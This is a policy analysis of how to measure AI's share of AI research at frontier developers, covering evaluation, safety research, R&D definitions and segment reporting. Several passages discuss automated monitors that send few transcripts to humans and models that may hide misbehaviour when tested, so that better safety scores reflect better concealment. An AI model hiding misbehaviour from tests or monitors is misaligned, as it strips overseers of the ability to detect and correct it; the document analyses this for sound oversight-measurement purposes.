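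The evidence from Anthropic's automated code reviewer has a similar weakness. Anthropic presents the bugs the reviewer caught in the retrospective test as mistakes its engineers had made and missed. The result shows that Claude can find many human errors, but its success rate on its own errors could be quite different.

Anthropic has checked at least one of its AI judges for bias. It repeated its study of next steps in research sessions on 127 separate moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the Claude judge preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore doesn't automatically favor Claude, but it could still be slightly biased toward it, because nobody knows what the right percentage would have been. Having people judge some of the same cases blind would help settle this.

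Automated checking also leaves people reviewing only a very small sample. According to IT之家, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and a system that checks actions before they happen had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and marks about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer examination, and about 50 of the highest priority go to a human reviewer. If 1% of the marked transcripts contained a real problem, reviewers could see at most 50 of those 1,000, so the process works only if the automated ranking puts the worst cases at the top.

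Evaluators also have no equivalent of the proof checkers that mathematicians can use. In October OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model, including formal versions of many of the proofs, which a computer can check without relying on an AI's judgment. The company still withdrew three manuscripts a day later because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. A similar error in an AI-written honesty test could go unnoticed for much longer, because no proof checker can establish that a model is honest.

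People aren't always better evaluators than AI systems. They get tired, and they can't read a billion decisions. Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems' extensive logs make their work easier to audit than a person's, and that automated oversight tools could become cheaper and more effective than human oversight. But a rise in AI's share of evaluation means something different from a rise in its share of product code. Readers would need separate figures for running tests, writing them and deciding whether a model has passed.

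### Safety research

Safety researchers look for ways to make models behave as intended and to detect when they don't. Their work can directly change how the next model is trained, or provide evidence that a company wants before it continues training. OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so slow safety work could delay a run.

The best-known case of AI doing this work is an Anthropic project from April 2026 on weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, as people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The floor is the score of the weak supervisor on its own, and the ceiling is the score of the strong model when it trains on correct answers. Researchers then measure how much of the gap a method recovers:

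recovered share = (score achieved − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a score of 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while a group of Claude agents recovered 97%. In the example, those results would be scores of 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared their findings with each other. They worked for 800 cumulative hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour.

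The comparison favours the agents in that they worked about ten times as many hours. Two people working a normal week put in about 80 hours, and they might have recovered more if they had worked for ten weeks. But the agents could work in parallel, so a company in a hurry might care more about how soon the work is finished than about how many hours it takes.

More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents had hundreds of hours to improve a fixed score, and they may have found methods that suited the small experiment particularly well. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Poor transfer wastes time and computing power in capabilities research, and in safety research it could also lead a company to believe wrongly that it has a way to supervise its next model.

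The choice of problem matters because the failures that most worry safety researchers may be ones that nobody has noticed yet, or that a model hides when it detects a test. Agents can't work towards a score for a failure that nobody has defined. Choosing between projects may also become harder as agents reduce the work each one takes. Anthropic says its staff, working with highly capable models, have already produced far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue.

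### Why compare safety with capabilities

Breaking the figures down by workstream can reveal important changes that an average can miss. It also lets readers see the ratio of safety work to capabilities work, which they can't get from an average.

The cases below use a hypothetical company with 100 people working on capabilities and 20 on safety. In each case, a team's output is its size multiplied by its uplift, which gives the number of people needed to do the same work without AI.

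| | Without AI | Capabilities ahead | Safety ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in capabilities | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Uplift in safety | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Capabilities output | 100 | 300 | 250 |
| Safety output | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| Average uplift per person | 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Capabilities output per unit of safety output | 5 | 10 | 3.1 |

The company could report an average uplift of 2.75 in either case. In one, AI has doubled the ratio of capabilities work to safety work, and the company would need to double its safety staff to restore the old ratio. In the other, safety work has grown relative to capabilities work without any hiring.

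Chan and colleagues give a reason to expect the first case: safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure. A pretraining researcher can see the loss fall, but if a model can hide its misbehaviour, a better score on a safety test may only mean that the model has become better at hiding it. They also note that researchers could spend the time they save on advancing capabilities instead of oversight. The weak-to-strong project is evidence on the other side, since the agents made fast progress once they had a score. How much AI can speed up safety research therefore depends heavily on how much of that research people can turn into measurable problems, which is partly evaluation work.

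The capabilities side may be moving very fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of that assessment, argues that capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms also takes compute for experiments. If compute and labour matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Since each discovery makes the next one harder, keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, so Cotra puts the present uplift at around 10.

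Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, and it is much higher than the range of 1.6 to 2.8 that emerged from the dispute over Kwa's model. That range covers only coding agents in the second quarter of 2026, whereas Cotra's figure covers all AI help and runs to October. Cotra notes that it is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic staff informally report from internal models. If capabilities researchers are ten times as productive, even a safety team with a fourfold uplift has fallen far behind.

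To compare the two kinds of work, Chan and colleagues recommend that companies start with the easiest methods, AI evaluations and staff surveys. Randomised trials would be more convincing but take much more effort. A survey would have to ask both groups about value as well as speed, because a safety researcher who runs five times as many experiments may not learn five times as much about whether the model is safe.

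Compute data are a poor measure of how much effort goes into safety research, and an even worse measure of how much of that effort comes from AI. Anthropic's September measurements include how it divides computing power between AI development and safety research, but the company notes that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model.

### Product code

AI has probably taken over product code faster than most research code. Much product code resembles existing software, automated tests can check it, and customer complaints or error rates soon reveal what the tests missed. A company can also reverse a bad change within minutes, which it can't do with a flawed pretraining run.

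Anthropic's 800 fixes to its programming interface, through which other companies' software calls its models, had several of these advantages. The fixes reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, so the result was easy to measure. The supervising engineer estimated that the work would have taken a human four years, or about a day and a quarter per fix. That is believable if the person has to understand someone else's code each time, and Anthropic says people struggle to hold so much unfamiliar context in their heads. The work was valuable to customers, but it probably had only a small, indirect effect on the next model, through revenue or more reliable service for any internal tools that use the same interface.

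The volume of code has risen sharply outside the AI companies too. By Anthropic's account, GitHub, where much of the world's software is written and shared, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. A commit can be as small as one corrected line, so the amount of useful software has not necessarily grown fourteenfold. If an AI company's product code grew at a similar rate, its overall AI share would rise almost regardless of what happened in research.

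### From product code to research

A sceptic could conclude that high automation of product code is no evidence of how much research is automated, because product code has clearer goals and better tests, and mistakes in it do less harm. On this view, a company-wide share of 80% or 90% mostly reflects the easiest work.

The counterargument is that the same agents and habits carry over between types of work. A model that can find a fault in a billing system can use much the same skill on a data pipeline, and an engineer who has learned to run several agents at once will do so on any project. OpenAI says the number of non-developers on its staff who use its coding agent, Codex, has grown twelvefold since August 2025, and that they regularly use it for technical work outside their job descriptions.

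Some evidence suggests that a coding agent can also contribute research ideas, the work that people expected to keep longest. According to The Rundown AI's account of interviews for OpenAI's November report, staff credited people with the ideas sampled from the work behind GPT-6 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. These are the recollections of OpenAI's own staff, who also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop".

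The reply holds only to the extent that research resembles product work. If half of a researcher's week is routine engineering, and agents do 90% of such work on the product side, they could perhaps do 45% of the researcher's week. The product figure is weak evidence about the other half, which includes deciding what to test and whether to believe the result. The gap between checking training runs and writing inference code is another reason for caution, since those tasks are closer to each other than either is to choosing a research problem. In October OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of delegated research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March.

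A developer could test the reply with its own records by comparing AI's monthly share of product code with its share of training code. If the training share reliably followed the product share by a few months, the product share would be a useful early warning, and an average dominated by product code would deserve more attention than it seems to. But agent use at OpenAI has grown faster among researchers than in other teams. If research teams generally adopt new agents first, product automation would rise too late to give early warning.

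## What counts as AI research and development

Comparing AI's share of product work with its share of research requires deciding which work counts as product and which as research. Work on a coding agent that a company both sells and uses in its own research, for example, could count as either, and the choice can change the published figure a great deal. Suppose a company's research teams do 1,000 hours of work in a month, 40% of it by AI. The team that builds the coding agent does 500 hours, 90% by AI, and engineers who make the model cheaper to serve do 100 hours, 60% by AI. AI's share of research and development is 40% if only the research teams count and 57% if all three groups do.

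### Definitions written for AI

Chan and colleagues define AI R&D as the activities that go into developing and improving AI systems, including safety and security research. They divide it into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Their headcount metric excludes business, marketing and legal staff. It also excludes product engineers, but their categories for computing power include serving customers, so a company using both would count the chips that serve its customers but not the engineers who built the service.

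*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines "AI R&D" by its results, as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". This covers collecting data, developing algorithms and training procedures, and making new tools for models to use. It also covers designing and manufacturing better hardware, as far as that improves AI. The report came out of a closed workshop in July 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society.

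The CSET definition therefore includes chip designers at companies that train no models. On a strict reading, though, it excludes safety research that makes a model more honest but no more capable. A company that adopted this definition could not use its R&D figures to compare how much AI helps with safety and with capabilities, because the figures would omit much of the safety work.

Infrastructure is a problem for both definitions. Toner and colleagues first group managing hardware with fundraising, hiring and office space, as things AI R&D depends on but that are not among its core functions. Later they include managing compute clusters among the engineering tasks of AI R&D itself. The inconsistency matters little in a workshop report, but in a reporting rule, whether a large team of engineers counts would depend on which version applied. Epoch AI's task list includes infrastructure work.

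### The OECD's five criteria

Governments have measured research and development in other industries for decades. Their common standard is the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. Its definition, in use in some form for more than half a century, covers creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge or to devise new applications of it. An activity has to meet five criteria:

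- Novel: in a business, the findings must be new to the company and not already in use in its industry.
- Creative: the work pursues original ideas and goes beyond routine changes.
- Uncertain: at the outset, nobody can say precisely what the result will be or how much time and money it will take.
- Systematic: the company plans and budgets for the work and keeps records of it.
- Transferable or reproducible: other researchers could use the results, even if the company keeps them secret.

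Novelty is hard to judge at a frontier developer because competitors keep many of their training methods secret. A team that develops a better method may not know whether a competitor already uses it.

A software project counts as R&D only if completing it requires a scientific or technological advance and it aims to resolve a scientific or technological uncertainty. Developing new algorithms based on new techniques qualifies, but routine maintenance, adding features for users, and building a website with existing tools do not. Debugging qualifies only until the project's experimental stage ends.

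These rules would exclude much of the everyday work of training a model if they were applied to each task separately. But the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), a draft annex to the manual, allows routine software work to count as part of a larger project. A company first asks whether the whole project is R&D, then whether the software is necessary for it, and then whether the software serves only that project. If the software has other uses, the company counts only part of its cost. A routine script that records the results of a new pretraining experiment would therefore count, even though the script itself is not research.

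The draft also covers each stage of a machine-learning project. Preparing data counts as R&D only when it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. Building and training a model is usually experimental development at best, because practitioners mostly apply existing model libraries to their own data. Monitoring and maintaining a finished system is the stage most strongly presumed not to be R&D. These rules suit a bank that trains a fraud detector better than a company that designs new model architectures.

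The criteria have a more serious drawback for measuring automation because, read literally, they would exclude any project in which agents did everything, from the idea to the conclusion. The OECD treats human input as inherent to creativity in R&D and requires a researcher to contribute to every R&D project. The 2025 draft raises a similar problem, warning that automation may turn the steps of machine learning into routine work, which could call into question whether they should still count as R&D.

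If a definition of AI research and development drops each task once AI can do it, people will always appear to do nearly all the research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work and agents do 60 of them without help, so AI's share is 60%. If a statistician then excludes the agents' work because they now consider it routine, only the 40 human hours remain and AI's share falls to zero.

### The US research tax credit

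The United States gives companies a tax credit for increasing their research, so its tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), also has to decide what research is. The current rules are in the eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, part of the government's online collection of federal regulations. They contain four requirements, which The Tax Adviser, a professional journal, calls the "four-part test":

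1. The company can treat the spending as a research expense under the tax code.
2. The work aims to discover technological information that removes an uncertainty about whether or how to make something, or about its design.
3. The company intends to use the result in a new or improved product, process, piece of software or similar "business component".
4. At least 80% of the research activities are part of a process of experimentation, in which the company evaluates alternatives, for example by simulation or systematic trial and error.

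Under the "shrinking-back rule", if a whole product fails the requirements, the company applies them to the product's most significant part, then to smaller parts, until one passes or the most basic element fails. In the official example, a new carburettor may qualify even though the motorcycle engine around it does not.

The credit requires less novelty than the OECD does, since a company doesn't have to go beyond what skilled professionals already know. A developer could claim the credit for working out a method that a rival had used for years. Neither set of rules requires the research to succeed.

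Chan and colleagues suggest that standard tax definitions could make R&D spending easier to compare between companies. They probably could, but they would also count a lot of work unrelated to the next model. For example, experiments with a new way to synchronise a chat app between phones could qualify. The definitions would also usually exclude the routine repairs that keep a training cluster running.

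The research credit has a separate rule for software that a company develops for its own use. Tax Notes' *Proposed Regs Address Research Credit for Internal Use Software* quotes the 1986 legislative history, in which Congress gave payroll, bookkeeping and personnel management as examples of internal uses that would not normally earn the credit. Today, software for such administrative functions has to pass an additional "high threshold of innovation" test. The software must offer a substantial, measurable improvement, its development must involve significant economic risk, and the company must be unable to buy an equivalent. Software developed for use in qualifying research is exempt from this test, so a tool for tracking experiments can qualify more easily than a payroll system.

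The tax rules also cover software used both for a company's own administration and by outsiders, such as customers. By default, the rules treat this software as internal, but the company can separate out any parts that only outsiders use. For the rest, it may count 25% of the research spending if it reasonably expects outsiders to account for at least 10% of the use. The true proportion won't always be 25%, but a fixed figure saves the company and the IRS from arguing over each case.

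### Three tests

These definitions rely on three ways of deciding whether a piece of work is AI R&D:

- The organisational test: did a team on an agreed list do the work?
- The purpose test: did the people who started the work intend it to help develop or improve models?
- The effect test: does the result enter the next model or speed up its making?

Chan and colleagues' headcount metric uses the organisational test. The OECD accepts a version of this test for universities and research institutes, where most projects can count as R&D because of where they take place. But it wants businesses to check projects against the five criteria. It also excludes routine testing, even when R&D staff carry it out. The US rule on internal-use software depends on purpose, and the CSET definition depends mainly on effect.

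The table shows how the tests apply to seven hard cases, assuming that the agreed list contains the pretraining, post-training, infrastructure, evaluation and safety teams, and that improving a model includes making it safer.

| Piece of work | Organisational | Purpose | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent for customers that researchers also use | No | Partly | Yes |
| Reinforcement-learning environment from a contractor | No | Yes | Yes, once training uses it |
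| Kernel that cuts serving costs and speeds up training | No | No | Yes |
| Hazard test that becomes a training target | Yes | Yes | Only after it becomes a target |
| Customer conversations that become training data | No | No | Yes |
| Interpretability finding that improves training | Yes | Yes | Only after training changes |
| Cluster scheduler | Yes | Partly | Yes |

### Product work that helps research

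Product engineers build the coding agent, so the work doesn't count as AI R&D under the organisational test. Whether it counts by purpose depends on whether the company built the agent only for customers or also for its own researchers. Toner and colleagues point out that AI R&D tasks are among the uses most familiar to model developers, who naturally test and adapt new models for them. The work counts more clearly by effect, because researchers who finish their experiments sooner can improve the next model sooner.

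US tax rules offer two ways to handle the mixture. The IRS goes by what a company intended when it began development, and treats later improvements made for a different purpose as separate software. If a company first built the agent for sale and then added a feature for launching jobs on its own training cluster, only the feature would count as research. Under the shrinking-back rule, a company might instead divide the agent by component, so that the code that lets it work through long tasks could count but its subscription page would not.

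A kernel here is a small program that does one calculation on a chip. Suppose the serving team writes a faster one to reduce the cost of answering customers, and the pretraining team later adopts it. If the calculation took 30% of training time and the new kernel halves that, the whole run takes 15% less time. Many research projects achieve less, but the kernel counts only under the effect test. Under the OECD's criteria, it could also be R&D in its own right if the speedup came from a new technique.

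Post-training staff who select, clean and label customer conversations are doing AI R&D under all three tests. The conversations themselves pass only the effect test, and counting them would give absurd results. Because the model wrote half of every exchange, a company could report a year of ordinary customer chats as AI labour in research. The OECD's draft avoids this by excluding the cost of data preparation that also serves ongoing business needs.

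### Work from outside the company

The organisational test excludes an environment built by a contractor, even if its only purpose is to train a model, because the contractor's staff are not on the developer's list of teams. At the CSET workshop, an employee of a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement-learning environments. If that employee was on a post-training team, the work would count under the organisational test, with a very high AI share. If the company had bought a thousand similar environments instead, its records would contain an invoice but no research work.

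Under the OECD's rule for outsourced software, if the contractor's work is R&D in its own right, the contractor reports it as R&D performed in-house and the buyer records an external purchase. If the work is routine but necessary for the buyer's research, the buyer counts the cost and the contractor reports nothing. The rule prevents double counting when both follow it, but the OECD warns that buyers may overreport and that surveys may miss contractors.

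The rule also deals only with money. To calculate AI's share, the developer would need to know how much of the environment the contractor's agents built, which a contractor that charges for expert human labour may not want to disclose.

### Research with a delayed effect

Suppose evaluation staff write a test of whether a model will help someone make a dangerous chemical, and the company uses it to decide whether a model is safe to release. At first the test is safety research, but it doesn't affect how the next model is made. Later, post-training staff reward the model for refusing the test's questions, so the test becomes part of training.

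Under British tax guidance, which the OECD summarises in its draft, testing counts as R&D when its results feed back into development, but not when it only confirms that finished software works. By this distinction, the hazard test would start to count as R&D on the day the post-training team adopted it. Recording that date would also help in interpreting scores, because a good score means less once a model has trained on the test.

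Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. A researcher might discover why a model keeps making a certain kind of error, and two years later the pretraining team might use the finding to choose better data. Chan and colleagues would count the research from the start, as would the OECD, whose definition includes basic research with no application in view. Under the effect test, the company would report none of this research in the year of the discovery and would have to revise that year's figures later.

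A strict effect test, which counts only work that improved the next model, leaves out unsuccessful experiments. If agents run 1,000 experiments and ten improve the model, the test counts only those ten. The other 990 also used researchers' time and computing power, and many showed the team what to avoid. The test therefore has to count work that influenced a decision about the model, even a decision to leave something out.

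### The cluster scheduler

A scheduler decides which jobs run on which chips, and when. The infrastructure team is on the list, so its work on the scheduler passes the organisational test, but that work has a mixed purpose if the same cluster trains models and serves customers. The company could follow the OECD's approach to shared software and divide the cost. If 70% of the cluster's chip-hours went to research and training, 70% of the work on the scheduler would count.

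The tax regulations contain a close parallel in two examples about software that spreads requests over several web servers. In the first, a company chooses a standard method without testing any alternative, and the work does not qualify as research. In the second, existing algorithms can't handle the company's volatile traffic, so it has to design and test several new ones, and the work qualifies because of this experimentation.

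That distinction makes sense for a subsidy, which is meant to encourage companies to try things they otherwise might not, but it is less useful for tracking how fast AI helps to build AI. A standard scheduler that an agent installs in an afternoon could save the training teams as much time as an original one that took a year to invent.

### The errors each test invites

The organisational test is the easiest to audit, since an auditor can compare the list of teams with payroll records and the user names in agent logs. But a company could easily evade it by buying work from contractors or putting its infrastructure engineers in a product division, and even a reorganisation done for other reasons can change the reported figure. The test also overcounts, because it includes everything a research team does, even building a website for its published papers.

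The purpose test would cover the contractor's environment and the relocated engineers. But people often have several purposes, and a company can describe a project in whatever way suits it. Purposes can also change midway through a project. According to Mondaq's *IRS Declines to Broaden R&D Rules on Internal Use Software*, several commentators objected for this reason to the rule that fixes the purpose of software at the start of a project, but the IRS kept it. Coding agents may make purpose somewhat easier to check, since people give them written requests that a company can keep. An auditor could read a sample of these requests instead of relying on a project description written for the audit.

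People worry that automated AI research could speed up the development of more capable AI, and the effect test comes closest to addressing that concern. The kernel counts as AI R&D only under this test, which is also the one least affected by moving people between departments. Its main weakness is that the answer often comes too late. It also needs a cut-off, because almost everything a company does has some effect on its next model. Fundraising, for example, pays for chips, and Toner and colleagues include it among the functions that AI R&D depends on.

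Tracing an effect to its cause takes a lot of work, even after the event. METR's estimate of AI's contribution at Anthropic was still tentative after weeks of work with private records, and no company could investigate every code change this way.

A company could instead classify work by team and purpose when it begins, then check a year later what a random sample of projects contributed to. If 30 of 200 sampled product projects had helped build the next model, the true proportion would probably be between 10% and 20%. That would show roughly how much the routine figures miss. It would not determine how to classify any single project, and engineers would still have to judge what "helped" means.

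### Is the boundary too blurred to regulate?

A sceptic could call these distinctions artificial. According to the OECD, Amazon made a similar argument to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates companies' financial reporting. Amazon refused to report R&D separately in its accounts because its staff research, design, develop and maintain new and existing products at the same time. It argued that "any dividing line" between research costs and other costs would be imprecise.

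The argument is stronger for a frontier developer than for a retailer. The developer's main product is the model, its researchers use that model to build the next one, and its customers' conversations may become training data. If a law required such a company to separate research from product work, the figures might depend more on how its lawyers classified the work than on what its engineers did.

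The usual reply is that tax and statistical offices routinely work with blurred boundaries. Amazon does too. Its published accounts report unclaimed R&D tax credits, so it must have some way of identifying research when money depends on it, even if the result is imprecise.

These offices also sort activities into categories so that they don't have to decide every case from first principles. The IRS's *Audit guidelines on the application of the process of experimentation* sort software activities by the risk that they do not qualify. High-risk activities, such as maintaining existing software, configuring a purchased program or finding bugs, usually do not qualify. Moderate-risk activities often fail, and low-risk ones rarely do. Auditors can then concentrate on the claims most likely to be wrong. Australia divides research into "core" and "supporting" activities, so routine work that an experiment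 needs can qualify without being classed as an experiment.

It is less clear how well this works. The rule on internal-use software took thirty years to settle. Congress created the exclusion in 1986 and left the exceptions to Treasury regulations. The Treasury and the IRS later had to revise one attempt, TD 8930, which covered both internal-use software and the meaning of experimentation. The final rules on internal-use software appeared in the Federal Register in October 2016. AI companies' methods change within months, so a definition that took even three years to write could be out of date by the time it came into force.

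Enforcement has also taken a lot of resources. The IRS's *Research Credit Claims Audit Techniques Guide (RCCATG)*, from 2008, describes research credit claims as a top compliance issue for large and mid-size businesses. Companies often filed the claims at the end of an audit, and examining them left fewer resources for other significant issues.

Statistical offices have less at stake in each case, but they also have trouble classifying software work. In the United States, nearly 43% of the R&D that businesses performed in 2021, about $270 billion out of $634 billion, was for software products or software embedded in other products. The OECD warns that when software is this important, small differences in judgement about what qualifies as R&D can have very large effects on the statistics. It says software may be the main reason people ask it to clarify the manual, and it sees signs that companies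 are becoming less willing to separate R&D from other technical work.

The OECD also struggles to assess how serious the misreporting is, because secrecy rules prevent experts from examining companies' answers together. No tax or statistical office appears to have published an estimate of how often it misclassifies software. Governments can run a system with a blurred boundary, and companies will comply with it, but that doesn't show that the resulting numbers are accurate. In its final guidance on software, the OECD still calls on national authorities to review how they measure it.

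Companies' incentives would also differ. A company that claims a tax credit gains by calling more of its work research, though auditors push back. Chan and colleagues worry that developers might understate automation for fear of government intervention. A developer could do so by classifying its most automated work as product development. Tax records would provide a partial check. A company that had relied on the exemption for software used in research could hardly tell another regulator that the same software was only a product. The check is partial because the credit also covers research on products.

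The effect of an unclear boundary around AI R&D depends on how much work is in dispute. If disputed work makes up a fraction *q* of the total, and AI's share is *d* in that work and *a* in the rest, including it changes the overall share by *q*(*d* − *a*). With *q* at 10%, *d* at 90% and *a* at 40%, the difference is five percentage points, which a reader could tolerate when the overall share is rising by 20 points a year. If half the work is in dispute, the difference is 25 points, which is more than the year's increase.

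A company could reduce the problem by reporting the hours and AI share of disputed work separately. Readers who think the coding agent is research could then add it to the total. Companies could still hide work in the undisputed product category, but they could publish figures without first settling every hard case.

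## Keeping categories comparable over time and between companies

Even after a company settles what counts as AI research and development, its figures for each workstream can change without anyone working differently. Suppose a company counts the tasks that its training and infrastructure teams complete in a quarter, then moves the people who maintain its experiment-launching tools from training to infrastructure. They work as before, but their 100 tasks, 60 of which AI does, now count under infrastructure.

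| | AI's tasks before the move | AI's tasks after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 160 of 400 (40%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| Infrastructure | 480 of 600 (80%) | 540 of 700 (77%) |
| Whole company | 640 of 1,000 (64%) | 640 of 1,000 (64%) |

When people move from training to infrastructure and take their tasks with them, AI's share falls in both workstreams, while the company's total stays at 64%. This is called the Will Rogers effect, after a joke attributed to the American comedian that people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. AI does 60% of the tasks that move, which is more than training's 40% and less than infrastructure's 80%, so the move lowers both averages. Moving the same people back would raise both.

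The Will Rogers effect distorts the separate category figures that readers would use to avoid the distortion Simpson's paradox can cause in a company-wide average. The Will Rogers effect can also hide a real change. If AI had taken over another 16 of the 300 remaining training tasks in the same quarter, training's figure would still have fallen from 40% to 39%.

### Other sources of drift

Many people and systems serve several workstreams, so a company needs an allocation rule to divide their work. Suppose a shared tools team does 200 hours of work, 90% of it by AI. The training team does 300 hours of its own, 40% by AI, and the product team does 500, 80% by AI. If the company divides the tools team's hours by support requests, and training sends 20% of the requests, training receives 40 of the hours and its AI share is 46%. If the company divides them by chip-hours, and training uses 80%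 of the chip-hours, training receives 160 hours and its AI share is 57%. The product team's AI share hardly changes (82% when dividing by requests, 81% by chip-hours).

A rule based on chip-hours also makes the AI share depend on the training schedule. When a large run ends and training's portion of the chips drops to 40%, the AI share drops to about 51%, even though the training and tools teams are working just as they did before.

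Automation changes the list of tasks. Chan and colleagues warn that staff surveys can miss the gains from automating a task once researchers no longer consider it part of their job. These surveys can also miss new kinds of work, such as reading AI logs. Suppose staff in the training team with 400 tasks stop listing 80 of AI's 160 tasks because an agent now does them every night without anyone asking. They also take on 80 new tasks checking AI's output. A survey would still count 400 tasks, but only 80 done by AI, so AI's share would fall from 40% to 20%. Part of that fall is real, because the checking is new human work. In a complete count, AI would have done 160 of 480 tasks, or 33%.

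If agents do the checking, the error goes the other way. Suppose a second agent reviews each of the 160 tasks, and the company counts every review as a task. AI's share rises to 320 of 560, or 57%, although people still do the same 240 tasks.

A growing "other" category can also distort AI's measured share of a workstream. An agent might build a test, repair the cluster software that the test runs on and write up the results, and a classifier could reasonably put the whole job under "other". If evaluation has 100 tasks, 60 of them done by AI, and 30 of AI's tasks move to "other", AI's share of evaluation falls from 60% to 43% (30 of 70). As companies hand whole projects to agents, more of AI's work could fall outside the named workstreams.

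Companies are also hard to compare because they draw team lines differently. Suppose two companies do identical work. Each has 300 core post-training tasks, 90 of them done by AI, and 200 tasks building reinforcement-learning environments, 170 of them done by AI. One company includes its environment builders in its post-training team, so it reports an AI share of 52% for post-training. The other puts them in a separate data team and reports 30%. A reader would probably conclude that the first company was well ahead. Chan and colleagues see a similar difficulty in comparing error rates, since one company may count a quick glance as human review while another counts only a detailed audit.

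### Segment reporting in company accounts

Accountants have dealt with similar problems for decades. Investors in a company with several businesses want to see how each one is doing, but companies keep reorganising. Listed companies therefore have to break down revenue, profit and other items by business in their accounts, which is called segment reporting. Most countries outside the United States use the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 8 Operating Segments*. American companies follow a very similar standard, ASC 280, from the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB).

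Under both standards, segments follow the company's internal organisation. An operating segment is a part of the business that can earn revenue and incur expenses, and it has its own financial information. Its results go regularly to the "chief operating decision maker", often the chief executive, who uses them to allocate resources. If managers are responsible for two overlapping sets of components, such as products and regions, the international standard requires the company to choose the set that best helps readers understand the business.

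A pretraining team would not normally be an operating segment, because departments that earn no revenue usually don't qualify. Existing accounts therefore won't include figures by workstream, but companies could apply the same segment-reporting methods to workstreams.

A company must show a segment separately if it has at least 10% of the combined revenue or assets of all segments, or if its profit or loss passes a similar 10% test. PwC's *Excerpt from ASC 280-10-50-12* gives the same tests for American companies. Requiring a team to pass only one of several size tests would also suit AI figures, because a training team that merges too few lines of code to pass one test could still pass another based on staff hours.

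The separately reported segments must together cover at least 75% of the company's external revenue. The rest goes into an "all other segments" category, whose revenue sources the company must describe. A company with more than ten reported segments should consider whether the detail is too fine to be useful. If a segment falls below the size tests but managers still consider it significant, the company keeps reporting it, which prevents gaps in the series.

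When a reorganisation changes the segments, the company recalculates earlier periods on the new basis. Deloitte's *Restatement of Segment Data Because of Changes in Reportable Segments* quotes the FASB's explanation that such changes "interrupt trends" that investors rely on. A company may skip only the individual items that are impracticable to recalculate, for instance after a fundamental reorganisation. It must then show the current year on both the old and new bases, unless that is also impracticable. Deloitte expects cases where a company can't restate to be unusual.

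The American rules are less strict about allocation. A company that changes how it divides central costs between segments has to disclose the change and its effect on segment profit, but it need not recalculate earlier years. This would be a serious gap for AI shares. In the shared tools team example, switching allocation rules moved the training figure by more than 11 points, while the reorganisation in the first example moved it by less than seven.

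### Whether companies hide or shift results

Until the late 1990s, American companies reported segments by industry, a term defined so loosely that a company with many different businesses could report them all as one. The FASB then told companies to follow their internal organisation instead, and they had to restate their last old-rule year under the new rule. *The Impact of SFAS No. 131 on Information and Monitoring* (Berger and Hann, 2003) studied the change by comparing the two reports on the same company for the same year. Since the business was the same, any difference between the reports had to come from the rule.

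Of the 2,999 companies in the sample, 664 (22%) reported more than one segment under the old rule and 1,207 (40%) under the new one. The number of segments rose at 23% of companies and fell at fewer than 2%. IBM went from one segment to seven. Analysts' earnings forecasts became significantly more accurate for companies whose number of segments changed, which suggests that the old reports had left out useful information.

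Investors tend to value diversified companies at a discount. Before the rule changed, they applied only a small discount to companies that hid their diversification by reporting a single segment. After those companies published restated reports, the discount grew to slightly more than the average for companies that had reported several segments all along. Companies whose new reports revealed larger transfers of money between segments had also cut those transfers more in the year before their first report under the new rule. So a more detailed breakdown may affect how managers behave as well as what outsiders know.

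The new rule had a drawback, because each company could now define segment profit in its own way. Berger and Hann describe the change as trading comparability for relevance. Companies reporting AI figures would face the same trade-off. Figures by team would show how a company runs its research, but readers could not safely compare them with another company's figures. Common categories would allow the comparison, but if the definitions were vague, companies could again put very different work under one heading.

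Companies still had some freedom to combine businesses in their reports after the change. *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting*, a working paper from the US Census Bureau, tests how they used it by comparing their published segments with confidential plant data. The researchers grouped each company's plants by detailed industry code and checked whether each group was reported as its own segment or as part of a larger one. Companies were more likely to merge a group into a larger segment when separate figures could have helped competitors or exposed poor management, and when the rules left more room for judgement. But among companies that reported only one segment, the researchers found no evidence that managers were trying to hide poor management.

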